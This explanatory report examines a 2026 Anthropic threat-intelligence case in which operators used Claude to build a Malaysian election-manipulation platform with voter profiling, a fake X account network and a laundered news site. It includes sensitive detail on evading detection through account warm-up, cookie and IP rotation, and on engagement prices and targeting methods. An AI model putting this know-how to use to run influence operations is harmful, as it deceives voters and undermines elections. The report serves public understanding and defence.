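# The Claude-Powered Influence Operation Aimed at Malaysian Voters (2026)

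## What did Anthropic report, and what does a newcomer need to know first?

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic, a US AI company, reported that it had removed an account whose users had used its AI model, Claude, to help run a commercial election-manipulation platform aimed mainly at Malaysia. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the platform profiled voters in all 222 of the country's parliamentary constituencies, managed about a thousand fake accounts on the social network X, ran a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse and produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Anthropic linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, and said the company sold access to it. BBS Bilisim denies involvement.

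Nearly all the inside detail comes from Anthropic, which, unlike outsiders, could read what the operators typed into Claude. The first press coverage, including Bianet's *Turkey-based company linked to Malaysian election influence operation using Claude* (2026) in Turkey and Koh's *Turkish firm offered AI-driven 'political ops' tool targeting Malaysia, Anthropic finds* (2026) in Malaysia, relayed Anthropic's findings with some small changes. For example, Anthropic wrote that the operators sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator and that it found no evidence they got one. The summary in *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, made the firmer claim that they had pursued the contract "unsuccessfully".

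### Anthropic, Claude and Claude Code

Anthropic develops Claude, a family of large language models of different sizes and strengths. A large language model is software that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and then writes text or computer code in response to instructions in ordinary language. People use Claude through a chat application, and businesses can connect their own programs to it. Anthropic says the misuse it describes involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Its stronger Fable and Mythos models were involved in only one case, an illicit attempt at distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers) unrelated to Malaysia.

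Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programming with Claude. A user describes what a piece of software should do, and Claude writes the code, runs it and revises it to fix errors. Much of what the operators wanted was software. Anthropic reports that they used Claude Code to build dashboards, the screens from which they managed the fake accounts and tracked the likes and views those accounts produced.

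### Influence operations, and influence for sale

Anthropic defines influence operations as efforts to manipulate the information environment, including political, civic and public discourse. The people behind them intend to deceive others, or to distort or covertly influence what others perceive, believe or do, "typically while concealing the activity's origin, sponsorship, or coordination". Anthropic gives the example of an actor who creates a hundred accounts on social media, passes them off as those of a country's ordinary citizens and uses them all to push one political view for a week.

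The definition requires deception, so it excludes a lot of aggressive but open campaigning, such as a party using census data to send different leaflets to different districts under its own name. But the message itself does not have to be false. A hundred invented citizens who praise a real policy for real reasons still mislead readers about how many people hold that opinion. An operation also does not have to succeed to count. Anthropic called the Malaysian platform an influence operation despite placing it in the second-lowest of six categories on a scale of how far such efforts spread.

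Influence-as-a-service is the commercial version, in which a private firm runs influence operations for paying clients. Anthropic says clients buy the service because it lets them plausibly deny a role and gives them a capability they could not or would rather not build themselves. In another case in the same report, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, and found that the sites changed their politics to suit whoever was paying.

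When an influence operation is sold as a service, investigators trying to establish who is responsible have to identify both the seller and the buyer. Finding the seller does not reveal the buyer, and the slant of the content is at best a hint about who paid for it. In the Malaysian case, Anthropic names a seller but no buyer.

### The September 2026 report

A threat intelligence report is a genre that comes from computer security. A company describes who has been attacking or abusing its systems and how, and usually adds technical traces, such as web domains, server addresses and account names, so that other companies can look for the same people. Anthropic had published earlier ones in March, August and November 2025. The September 2026 edition covers activity that its Threat Intelligence team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas:

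- cyber operations
- influence operations
- surveillance
- scams and fraud
- biological misuse
- conventional weapons development
- distillation

The report was released on 10 September, according to a Bianet article dated the next day. The report's title gives only the month.

Anthropic gives each actor a label beginning with GTG, for Generative Threat Group, its in-house term for actors it has seen abusing AI. The Malaysian actor is GTG-84005, one of nine cases in the chapter on influence operations. The other eight are a varied lot:

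- a Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic
- the French agency with its 70 news sites
- staff and contractors producing material for Russian state media
- three Iranian state-aligned propaganda bodies, which Anthropic treats as one case
- a one-man fake-news operation in Bangladesh
- a network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group
- a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya
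- an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood that Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates

Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, and that they are not typical misuse. Readers therefore can't tell from them how common election manipulation with Claude is, or whether Malaysia attracts more of it than its neighbours.

Anthropic can also observe only part of an influence operation. A social network generally encounters an operation when the posts are already circulating. Anthropic may see it earlier and in detail, while the operators are still planning, choosing targets and writing material. It acknowledges that it can no longer observe an operation directly once the operation goes live. From then on, it relies on open-source research, data from other companies and public reporting. Its evidence on what the Malaysian operators asked Claude to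 build is therefore much stronger than its evidence on what happened to the product afterwards. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how the story looks, because the operators used its tool and the report presents its safeguards at work. That makes outside confirmation more valuable, though it is no reason to disbelieve the account.

### How Malaysia votes

The Dewan Rakyat, the lower house of Malaysia's Parliament, has 222 seats, and a government needs 112 for a majority when all are filled. Each constituency elects one member by first-past-the-post, so the candidate with the most votes wins, even with well under half the total. Votes for losing candidates don't help their parties win seats elsewhere.

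A coalition can therefore win the most votes nationally and still lose the election. In 2013 the opposition alliance, led by Anwar Ibrahim, won 50.9% of the vote but only 89 seats, while Barisan Nasional, the coalition then in power, won 47.4% and 133 seats. A few thousand votes in a close constituency can matter more than a hundred thousand in a safe one, which is presumably why a firm selling election services would advertise a profile of every seat. About 21.2 million people were registered to vote in the general election of November 2022, roughly 42% more than in the previous one, after Malaysia lowered the voting age to 18 and began to register voters automatically.

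No coalition won a majority in the 2022 election. Anwar's Pakatan Harapan came first with 38% of the vote and roughly 80 seats, and he became prime minister, leading what Malaysians call the unity government. His partners include parties from the Borneo states of Sarawak and Sabah, as well as his longtime opponent, Barisan Nasional. Its main party, the United Malays National Organisation (UMNO), led every federal government from independence in 1957 until 2018. On paper, Anwar has the support of 150 members of parliament, as Teoh reported in *Malaysia GE16* (2026), and 30 of them belong to Barisan Nasional.

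By the time Anthropic published, that partnership was openly strained. Barisan Nasional had won state elections in Johor in July and Negeri Sembilan in August with a new ally, the Islamist party PAS, which leads the federal opposition. On 3 September Ahmad Zahid Hamidi, UMNO's president and Anwar's deputy prime minister, called for a general election "the earlier the better". Later that month he promised that his coalition would leave the government as soon as Parliament was dissolved, according to The Straits Times' *Barisan Nasional to leave unity govt once Parliament is dissolved* (2026). By 20 November the coalition was negotiating over seats with the opposition but had not committed to a pact, as CNA reported in *Ahead of Malaysia's next general election, BN reminds PN* (2026).

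The main opposition coalition, Perikatan Nasional, is also divided. In June 2026 PAS cut ties with Bersatu, until then its chief partner (CNA, *Malaysia's PAS severs ties with Bersatu*, 2026). "Government" and "opposition" are therefore loose terms in Malaysia in 2026. Material that flatters the prime minister does not necessarily help the other parties in his cabinet, some of which expect to run against him.

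Malaysia's next general election will be its sixteenth (GE16). Parliament's term ends in December 2027, and an election must follow within 60 days of dissolution. On 25 November 2026 Anwar said that the vote had to take place before February 2028 and would probably fall shortly before or after National Day, 31 August 2027, as Malaysiakini reported in *GE16 likely before or after National Day 2027, says PM* (2026). Teoh, writing in September, thought October or November 2027 most likely. On either estimate, Anthropic exposed the platform about a year before the election. Anthropic does not tie the platform to a particular election, though the same chapter links other operations to Moldova's 2025 election and Kenya's 2027 election.

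### Race, religion and royalty

Malaysians use "3R" as shorthand for race, religion and royalty, the subjects they treat as most politically sensitive. Anthropic says the operators used electoral and census data to target these divisions.

The constitution ties the three together. It makes Islam the religion of the federation, defines a Malay as (among other things) a Muslim, and protects a special position for Malays and for the indigenous peoples of Sabah and Sarawak. Muslims make up about 63.5% of the population, Buddhists 18.7%, Christians 9.1% and Hindus 6.1%, and these religious divisions largely follow ethnic ones. Nine of the states have hereditary Malay rulers, who choose a king from among themselves for a five-year term. The king has a real role in politics when no party has a majority, as in 2022, and Zahid described his coalition's commitment to the unity government as a promise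 to the king.

A claim that a politician has insulted Islam can therefore quickly become an argument about Malay rights or loyalty to the throne. The memory of May 1969, when deadly violence between Malays and Chinese followed a general election, still shapes how officials respond to such arguments. The Sedition Act, a colonial-era law, makes it an offence to stir up hostility between races or disaffection against the rulers. Politicians also raise these subjects openly. In the interview in which he discussed the election date, Anwar complained that social media made it easy for people to pose as experts and offer religious interpretations for political ends.

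### The communications regulator

The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) regulates telecommunications, broadcasting and online services in Malaysia. It issues licences, enforces the country's communications law and asks internet platforms to take down content it considers unlawful. Since January 2025 the largest social media and messaging services have also needed a licence.

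MCMC, the regulator that would normally investigate a network of fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters, is in an awkward position because, according to Anthropic, the operators sought a contract from it. MCMC says it had no part in the activities Anthropic described.

### Timeline

- **10 May 2026:** Registration date of the Malaysia Pulse web domain, as given by Anthropic.
- **By the end of August 2026:** Anthropic removes the account. It gives no exact date, but its report covers only activity that it disrupted up to August.
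- **10 September 2026:** Anthropic publishes the report.
- **11 September 2026:** BBS Bilisim denies involvement. MCMC issues its own denial, which Haizan quotes in *Laporan Anthropic* (2026), and says it is examining the report.
- **4 November 2026:** Fahmi Fadzil, the communications minister, says MCMC is seeking further information and clarification from Anthropic, according to The Star's *MCMC quizzing Anthropic on voter manipulation claim, says Fahmi* (2026).
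- **18 November 2026:** Parliament hears that MCMC is still seeking details, according to The Star's *MCMC seeks details from Anthropic over alleged AI use in political manipulation* (2026).
- **23 November 2026:** The inquiry has made no progress and MCMC is waiting for Anthropic to respond, as Morden reports in *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (2026).

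## How did the platform profile voters constituency by constituency?

Anthropic describes the voter-profiling system in only a few sentences. The operators used Claude to build software that profiled and targeted voters around the 3R subjects, "constituency by constituency", in all 222 seats. They loaded it with real census and electoral data and "millions of voter records". Koh described the result as constituency profiles for micro-targeting, which means sending different messages to small groups based on what the sender knows about them.

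Anthropic's description leaves out where the voter records came from and what they contained, and "millions" could mean a tenth of Malaysia's roughly 21 million registered voters or nearly all of them.

Anthropic also does not say whether the profiles described individuals or areas. "Constituency by constituency" suggests areas, but voter records normally have one row per person and would have allowed individual profiles. In its case on the exiled Iranian opposition group, Anthropic says that the operators profiled individuals and grouped them by city, age, occupation and arrest history. It makes no such statement about Malaysia, which is weak evidence that the Malaysian system profiled areas.

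Anthropic also doesn't say whether the operators ever sent anyone a message because of a profile. People all over the country can see an ordinary post on X, so to target voters in one constituency, the operators would have needed another channel, such as paid advertising or local messaging groups. Anthropic mentions neither. It had not yet answered the Malaysian regulator when Morden reported, and its answers might fill some of these gaps.

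### Census figures and election results

Nobody has publicly identified the files that the operators loaded. Much of what Anthropic describes, though, is available to anyone with an internet connection.

The Department of Statistics Malaysia (DOSM), which runs the census, publishes a free table of the population of all 222 constituencies from 2020 to 2022 on its open-data site, OpenDOSM. The 2020 figures come from that year's census, with adjustments, and the later ones are estimates that add births and net migration and subtract deaths. The table divides people only by sex and citizenship, so it can't be used on its own to find a constituency's racial makeup.

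Other official releases give figures by constituency. *Subnational Statistics of State Legislative Assembly*, from the Department of Statistics Malaysia (DOSM), puts the Bumiputera share (Malays and the country's other indigenous peoples) above 99.4% in three constituencies, Setiu, Jeli and Hulu Terengganu. The Chinese share is highest in Kepong, at 72.4%, and the Indian share is highest in Ipoh Barat, at 26.0%. DOSM's Kawasanku dashboard, which the Selangor Journal reported was launched in June 2022, adds data on household income and poverty.

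None of these tables measures what people think of the Malay rulers. Anyone who wants to target voters on "royalty" has to guess their views from their ethnicity or from whether their state has a ruler (four of the thirteen do not).

Election results take more work to collect. The Election Commission's website shows them one contest at a time, and the official gazette prints them as PDF files. Thevananthan (2025), in *The Malaysian Election Corpus (MECo)*, describes copying out 25,545 rows by hand because software that read the documents made errors about 10% of the time. The resulting free database lists the candidates' votes, the size of the electorate, the turnout and the majority for every federal and state general election since 1955. A programmer can now use it to sort all 222 federal seats by their last winning margin in a few minutes, with or without an AI model.

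### The electoral roll

The finer data depend on the electoral roll, the official list of voters. According to the legal text in International IDEA's *How is the national electoral register created?*, a chief registrar supervises the roll's preparation, publication and revision under the Election Commission's direction. The commission sells copies to a limited set of organisations, such as political parties, at prices that depend on the number of voters in the area.

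The commission assigns every voter to a polling district and, within it, to a polling stream. A stream is usually one classroom or hall with its own ballot box, voter list and published count. In *Who Moved?*, Thevananthan and Ong (2026) joined the roll to these counts for three elections in the state of Johor. Their largest dataset covers 4,889 streams and some 2.7 million voters, or roughly 550 per stream. The commission also sorts voters into streams by age. About half the voters in a district's first stream are 70 or over, and four fifths of those in its last stream are under 30. A stream's result is therefore a clue to how one age group in a neighbourhood voted.

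Accounts differ on whether the electoral roll records ethnicity. Thevananthan and Ong say it records both ethnicity and year of birth for each voter. Tindak Malaysia (2022), an electoral reform group, compiled a table of polling districts with percentages for ethnicity, age and sex, but notes that it calculated these itself and that no official ethnic data exist. The two sources may be describing different versions of the roll.

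Even a list of names and identity card numbers would reveal each voter's date of birth, place of birth and sex, which are encoded in the number. Names often indicate ethnicity, and a language model can guess it in bulk, though accuracy varies and there is no evidence that the operators tried this. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tested this on Lebanon's voter file, which records each voter's religious sect. Google's Gemini model correctly identified 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters, whose names are distinctive, but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other sects. In Malaysia the method would presumably work best where naming customs differ most, as between Malays and Chinese, and less well among the many indigenous groups of Sabah and Sarawak.

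### Alleged leaks

Sellers have also claimed to have voter data. In May 2022 the technology site SoyaCincau (2022) reported that a seller was offering, for US$10,000, a database that apparently covered every adult in Malaysia born between 1940 and 2004. The records held names, identity card numbers, mobile numbers, addresses, race, religion and photographs. As proof, the seller supplied the home minister's entry.

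A couple of weeks earlier, the same seller had offered data on 802,259 people, allegedly from the Election Commission's website. What appears to be the same data drew wide attention that November, days before the general election. Free Malaysia Today's *EC database of more than 800,000 users allegedly on sale online* (2022) described it as identity checks from 2019, when people could register to vote online. The seller asked US$2,000 and also claimed to hold the full roll of 22 million voters.

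*Personal info of 800,000 voters compromised by alleged breach of EC database* (Dissent, 2022) reports that the home minister called the November claims untrue, saying the commission releases only information such as names and identity card numbers. This denial is weak, because a thief might have taken data that the commission doesn't release. But the sellers had an obvious motive to exaggerate, and no published evidence connects any of these offers with the platform.

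### From tables to a profile

Anthropic does not explain how the operators' software turned data into profiles. An analyst with the same kinds of data would normally build them in four steps.

The first step is to join the tables. Official statistics identify each constituency by name and code (Ipoh Barat is P.065), so software can combine its population, ethnic shares, income and past results in a single row. The whole country fits in a small spreadsheet of 222 rows.

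Next comes an estimate of how each group votes. The ballot is secret, so no table records this directly. Thevananthan and Ong illustrate the usual method with two polling streams. One is 90% Malay and gives Barisan Nasional 55% of its votes, and the other is 30% Malay and gives it 25%. Suppose that Malays support the coalition at the same rate, *m*, in both places and that everyone else supports it at rate *n*. Then:

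0.9*m* + 0.1*n* = 55%

0.3*m* + 0.7*n* = 25%

The only solution is *m* = 60% and *n* = 10%. With thousands of streams, the analyst looks for the rates that best fit all of them.

The method's weak point is its assumption that members of a group behave the same way everywhere. When Thevananthan and Ong applied the simple version to Johor's July 2026 election, they got an estimate of minus 5.2% for Indian voters' support for Perikatan Nasional, the federal opposition coalition. They then built a better model that counted people by ethnicity and age together, and checked it against streams made up almost entirely of one group.

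The third step is to identify marginal seats by ranking constituencies on the winner's majority as a share of valid votes. The analyst can then compare the majority in each seat with the size of each group there. If a seat changed hands by 2,000 votes and 15,000 of its voters belong to a group whose turnout has fallen, that group will interest both sides.

Finally, someone chooses an issue. The data can narrow the options, but the choice is a political judgement. An honest campaign might respond to a group's falling turnout by promising the group something it wants. According to Anthropic, the operators chose material about race, religion and royalty.

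Profiles also go out of date. Thevananthan and Ong estimate that Perikatan Nasional's share of the vote among Malays aged 18 to 29 in Johor fell from 52.7% in November 2022 to 7.6% in July 2026. A profile of these voters based on the 2022 general election would have been badly wrong by the time Anthropic published its report. The two researchers do not expect a swing of that size elsewhere, because Johor is a Barisan Nasional stronghold.

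### A worked example: Ipoh Barat

Ipoh Barat, in the state of Perak, has the highest Indian share of any constituency, at 26.0%, but about three in four people there are not Indian. A profiling system would very likely label it the most Indian seat in Malaysia and suggest a message aimed at Indian voters, perhaps about Hindu temples. Most people who received that message would not be its intended audience.

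The figure is even less useful for working out how people vote. If we assume for simplicity that the electorate has the same ethnic mix as the population, 26 of every 100 voters in the seat are Indian. If a party has the support of 50 of those 100, its supporters could include all 26 Indians or none of them, and both cases fit the published figures. For any party with between 26 and 74 supporters out of 100, Indian support could be anywhere from zero to total. A seller could still put a confident number in the "Indian vote" column, but it would depend on an assumption from outside the published figures.

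Smaller areas narrow the possible range of a group's support only where that group is concentrated. In Thevananthan and Ong's example, a stream has 500 voters, of whom 300 are Malay, and 400 vote for Barisan Nasional. The 200 non-Malays can account for at most 200 of those votes, so at least 200 Malays must have voted for the coalition. This conclusion requires no assumption about how either group behaves. But few streams in Johor have many Indian voters, and even adding up the limits from every stream leaves a range of 0.3% to 96.5% of the Indian electorate for Barisan Nasional's Indian support in July 2026. Thevananthan and Ong warn readers not to cite their estimates for Indian voters. For Malays the range is 34.3% to 72.0%, and the researchers' best estimate is 64.1%.

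Ipoh Barat would probably drop out at the third step anyway. The Democratic Action Party, part of Anwar's coalition, has held the seat since 2004, so a client looking for close contests would choose other seats.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from an area's average, a problem the American sociologist William Robinson set out in 1950. In Johor, for example, results from streams made up almost entirely of people over 70 are a misleading guide to how the old vote. Johor's Chinese voters are older on average than its Malays, and those streams are 86% Chinese, while the over-70s as a whole are 51% Chinese. A model that treated age and ethnicity separately misjudged support for Barisan Nasional among the over-70s by as much as 19 points.

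In Setiu, by contrast, more than 99.4% of people are Bumiputera, so a guess about any one resident's ethnicity will almost always be right. But the guess is nearly useless for telling one party's supporters from another's, since almost all of them are Bumiputera.

If the operators held individual records that included ethnicity, they would not have had to guess it. They would still have had to guess voters' opinions, which the electoral roll does not record. Covering all 222 constituencies therefore shows only that the operators had a national dataset and working software. It does not show how much they knew about any voter, let alone whether their messages could persuade one.

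### Lawful targeting and data protection

Political parties, pollsters and academics do this kind of analysis, and in many countries the data is openly bought and sold. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) used voter files from L2, a US company that supplies them to candidates, parties, pollsters and consultants. Ong is a member of the Democratic Action Party and a former member of parliament. He and Thevananthan released their code for others to use.

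According to Anthropic, the platform differs from such open work because its profiling served deception. The operators may also have obtained the voter records improperly, but there is no public evidence either way.

Malaysia's main privacy law, the Personal Data Protection Act 2010, protects personal data in commercial transactions, including names and identity card numbers, according to the Asia Society. It treats religion and political opinion as sensitive, and a business generally needs a person's explicit consent to process such data.

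The Act has no special regime for voter records or political parties, so its coverage depends largely on what counts as "commercial". A party that uses the roll to canvass voters may well fall outside the Act, because canvassing is not obviously a commercial transaction. A company that sells voter profiles seems much more likely to be covered. Even then, the Act does not apply to data processed outside Malaysia unless someone intends to process them further inside the country, so it might not cover a platform that Anthropic links to Istanbul. It also exempts the federal and state governments, which limits its use against leaks from official databases.

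Singapore is clearer about whether data-protection law applies to political parties. Elections Department Singapore's *Management of Personal Data Under Relevant Laws* states that parties, candidates and election agents must comply with the country's data-protection law when they collect, use or disclose personal data. Malaysia's election and online-speech laws might still apply to the messages, whether or not its data-protection law covers the data behind them.

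## What did the thousand fake X accounts do?

According to Anthropic, the platform managed more than 1,000 fake accounts on X. The accounts reposted and shared the platform's content, and added likes and views to posts by chosen targets. Anthropic does not connect them with the constituency profiles.

The network was about four times as large as the group of commenting accounts in the French agency's operation, and about three times as large as the one in the Emirati case. It is unclear how many of the accounts were active. Each went through a preparation period, so the total could include some that had never posted anything political. Anthropic also does not say how many followers they had. Even a thousand accounts without followers would reach hardly any real people by reposting an article.

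### Making an account look real

Each account had what Anthropic calls "warm-up logic", which made it appear real for a period before the operators deployed it. An account with some ordinary history looks less suspicious to other users and to X's automated checks than a day-old account that only praises one politician.

The warm-up included regularly renewing cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning browser, and IP addresses, which identify internet connections. Both can expose a fake network, because a thousand unrelated users should not all share a browser or a connection. Anthropic says the operators used Claude to build and run the network, including the parts meant to avoid detection, but does not report how well those parts worked.

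### One million views for the prime minister

The operators' dashboard had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive in total. Anthropic saw a request to support Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim by giving his account one million views. Anthropic does not say who made the request or whether the views were delivered. Anwar may not have known about it, since anyone can send fake views to someone else's posts.

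A million views divided among 1,000 accounts is an average of 1,000 each, which is easier to reach than it sounds because of how X counts views. According to X's *About view counts*, anyone who is logged in and views a post counts as a viewer, whether or not they follow the author, and authors who look at their own posts count too. The same person can also count more than once, for example by opening a post on the web and then on a phone.

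X displays view counts on posts, not accounts, so the million views were presumably a total across many of Anwar's posts. If there were 100 posts, each of the thousand fake accounts would have had to view every post ten times. X does not explain how many repeat views it counts from one user, so the operators might have needed more attempts or more accounts.

Other kinds of engagement are harder to multiply than views, which need no text and don't reveal to other users who is behind them. Each account can follow a politician or like a post only once, so the network could add at most 1,000 followers to a politician or 1,000 likes to a post. An account can reply repeatedly, but each reply needs text that fits the conversation. Replies also appear under the account's name, so a sceptical reader can check the profile.

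### What inflated numbers are for

The most obvious use is to make someone look popular. View counts on X are public, and a high one suggests that many people are paying attention. Jon Roozenbeek, a researcher quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, says that bots can generate attention for a political candidate by simulating grassroots support. But views are a crude way to make someone look popular, because they measure attention rather than approval, and a post that people are mocking gets them too. A prime minister already gets plenty of attention, so a thousand friendly replies might improve his image more than a million views.

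Fake engagement may also lead social networks to show a post to more real people. Their recommendation systems, which choose the posts each user sees, generally learn from past reactions and may count fake ones as real. Likes, replies and reposts seem more likely to have this effect than views alone. The system could even rate a post as uninteresting if many accounts view it but few respond.

Finally, a seller needs results to show a client, and a rising view count is easier to observe than a change in voters' minds. With the view setting, a client could in principle order a number of views and then check the posts for them. The dashboards also kept their own tallies of likes and views, which Anthropic could not verify. Such a seller both produces and reports the numbers, and the client may learn very little about real voters from either the view counts or the tallies.

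### What fake accounts and views cost

Fake accounts and engagement are openly for sale. Most large platforms require new users to enter a code sent by text message. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes and sell them to people who want accounts in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of such verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The average worldwide price for X was about $0.10 in the year to July 2025.

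Across platforms, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification, but $0.08 in Russia. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where a visible phone number reveals the user's country. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for networks like Facebook, because an account registered in one country can post about another's election. The same is broadly true of X, which has begun to label accounts with their country of origin, though many vendors sell ways around that.

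The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, tested how much fake engagement costs (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026). In autumn 2025, its researchers set up 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and bought engagement for them from ten vendors. For €252, they received more than 100,000 fake likes, comments, shares and views from 30,011 fake accounts.

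The table applies the published prices to a network the size of the Malaysian one. The Cambridge prices for views and comments come from an earlier 2022 study and are averages for a typical social media post, not prices specific to X.

| Item | Published price | Cost at this scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message verification for X | about $0.10 | $100 for 1,000 accounts | University of Cambridge |
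| Ready-made X account | about €0.013 | €13 for 1,000 accounts | Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues |
| Views on X (2025) | €10 for 156,000 | €64 for one million | Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues |
| Views on a typical post (2022) | €10 for 90,000 | €111 for one million | University of Cambridge |
| Comments on a typical post (2022) | €10 for 200 | €50,000 for one million | University of Cambridge |

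In the 2022 figures, one comment cost as much as 450 views. The gap on X may have widened since then. In the 2025 test, X was the most expensive of the seven platforms for a mix of likes, comments, views and followers, even though the price of views alone had fallen.

These prices don't account for failures. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US accounts on Facebook, the codes worked 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. Platforms also find and remove bought engagement, and on X only 43% of it remained after four weeks. If views disappear at the same rate, a buyer would have to pay about €148 to have a million left after four weeks.

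The million views were probably among the cheapest things the platform could offer. A client who wanted only views could have bought them from an ordinary vendor for the price of a modest dinner. Anthropic doesn't report what access to the platform cost, but a higher price would have to be justified by something else, such as longer-lasting accounts or the convenience of getting voter profiles, fake news and fake accounts from one supplier.

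### How coordinated accounts are found

A single fake account can be very hard to recognise, but a group is easier because its members tend to behave alike. In the French agency's case, Anthropic noticed that the network's websites had published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. Most of the X accounts that promoted them were created in the same two months, and many had AI-generated profile photos. Any one of these signs could be innocent, but unrelated websites and accounts are unlikely to share all of them.

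Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues recommend that platforms look for such patterns in timing and in the relationships between accounts, and that they examine whole conversations rather than single posts. Their study includes an analysis of how bots have changed, by Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts. Older bots repeated themselves in large volumes, while newer ones post less often, coordinate more loosely and use AI to write text that suits the discussion they join. Warm-up also helps accounts blend in.

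X did fairly well in the 2025 test. Five weeks after the purchases, it had removed 82% of the X accounts that had delivered fake engagement, by the study's detailed count (the summary gives a combined figure of "approximately half" for accounts and interactions). At the 82% rate, a network of 1,000 accounts would shrink to 180 in five weeks. But the accounts in the test were cheap ones from bulk vendors, and the Malaysian network's operators had designed theirs to last, so they may have lost fewer.

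When the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, X removed only 2.5% of them within five days. Detection therefore depends heavily on X's own systems, especially for fake views. Journalists and researchers can see who reposted or replied to a politician, but only X can tell which accounts viewed the posts.

### X's rules and its response

X forbids nearly everything that Anthropic describes. X's *Authenticity* (2025) allows a person to run up to ten accounts if they serve different purposes, but not to use several accounts to boost the same content. It also bans fake personas that deceive others, buying and selling accounts, and paying anyone to inflate likes, reposts, follows or views. A client who ordered a million views would break the rules along with the seller, but the policy's text does not prohibit a politician from receiving views without asking for them.

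X's penalties range from a puzzle or a request for a phone number to permanent suspension, which X says it applies at first detection in severe cases. X can also limit the reach of an account's posts. In some cases involving multiple accounts, X may let the owner choose one to keep.

X does not appear to have commented publicly on the Malaysian network, though it publicised other removals around the same time. In August 2026 it announced that it had found about 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, some 200 of which had posted against AI data centres (TechRadar, *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*). In October, three weeks before the US midterm elections, it suspended 13,000 accounts it linked to influence operations involving Iran, China and Russia (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*).

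X may have removed the accounts without announcing it, so its silence is only weak evidence that it did nothing. It publishes little that would let outsiders check, and the latest transparency report that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found covered 2024. Anthropic included fake accounts among the technical traces it released, so X had at least some names to start from. X could also check its own records to see whether the prime minister's posts ever received the million views.

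## What were Malaysia Pulse and the fabricated dossiers?

Besides managing accounts, the platform produced Malaysia Pulse, a website that posed as an independent Malaysian news outlet, and dossiers that posed as intelligence reports. Anthropic covers both in a few sentences and does not discuss any particular article or allegation.

### How the site produced its articles

The first of Malaysia Pulse's two sources of material was real Malaysian journalism. The operators' software automatically copied stories from legitimate outlets, and Claude rewrote each one several times. The site then published the result under an invented reporter's name.

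The site also republished articles from foreign state media, including China's news agency Xinhua and international broadcaster CGTN, Russia's Sputnik and RIA Novosti, and the Moscow-based network TV BRICS. According to Anthropic, the site removed the credits to these outlets and presented the articles as independent Malaysian reporting.

It is unclear why the operators had Claude rewrite stories "several times". They may have wanted each rewrite to move the wording further from the original, making the copying harder to detect. Or they may have wanted several versions of one story for different accounts to share. People find a statement more believable when they have seen it before, which is known as the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains that campaigns have often exploited this effect by posting an identical message repeatedly.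 Paraphrases would make the repetition less obvious. But Anthropic mentions only one news site, which fits the first explanation better.

The site's domain dates from 10 May 2026, and Anthropic removed the account by the end of August, so the operators had at most about 16 weeks to use the account to fill the site. Anthropic doesn't say how many articles they published. For comparison, the French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles on roughly 70 sites, or about 127 per site.

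Anthropic also linked a YouTube channel to the operation. The channel's only video appeared a few weeks after the domain registration. The channel may have been a test, an abandoned idea or a project that the account's removal interrupted.

### Why a deceptive site publishes real news

Many of the rewritten Malaysian stories may have been accurate, since they began as ordinary journalism, but readers were misled about who had reported them. Covering floods, football and petrol prices makes a new website look like a newspaper rather than a propaganda site that only attacks one politician. A suspicious reader who checks two or three stories will find that they are true, and the operator can then publish an invented one among them.

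DC Weekly is a well-documented example from the United States. The site posed as an American news outlet until the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023 as part of a Russian influence operation. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied it in *Generative propaganda* (2025). It took most of its articles from other outlets and credited them to fictional journalists. It also planted more than a dozen invented stories among them, largely about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated an invented story that accused President Volodymyr Zelensky of buying luxury yachts. The researchers think the copied news served mainly as a backdrop for such stories.

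Rewriting can also add a slant without changing the facts. Some DC Weekly articles still contained notes from the language model, showing that the operators had asked for a cynical tone about the US government and NATO. In the French agency's case, Anthropic found that the network rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences and added politics to stories that had none.

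Anthropic does not report a political slant in Malaysia Pulse's rewritten articles. It says the operators used Claude to "rewrite and launder fake news", which suggests some of the material was false, but it doesn't identify any invented story on the site. The operators may still have been building a backdrop when they lost the account. They may also have wanted a working news site mainly to show clients.

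### What a language model changed at DC Weekly

DC Weekly is unusually useful to researchers because it changed its methods. Until 20 September 2023, it copied articles word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing US site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Then the wording became original, and one article carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 language model had generated it. Wack and colleagues had collected a nearly complete record of the site's posts before its exposure, and compared articles before and after the switch. Their sample contained 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

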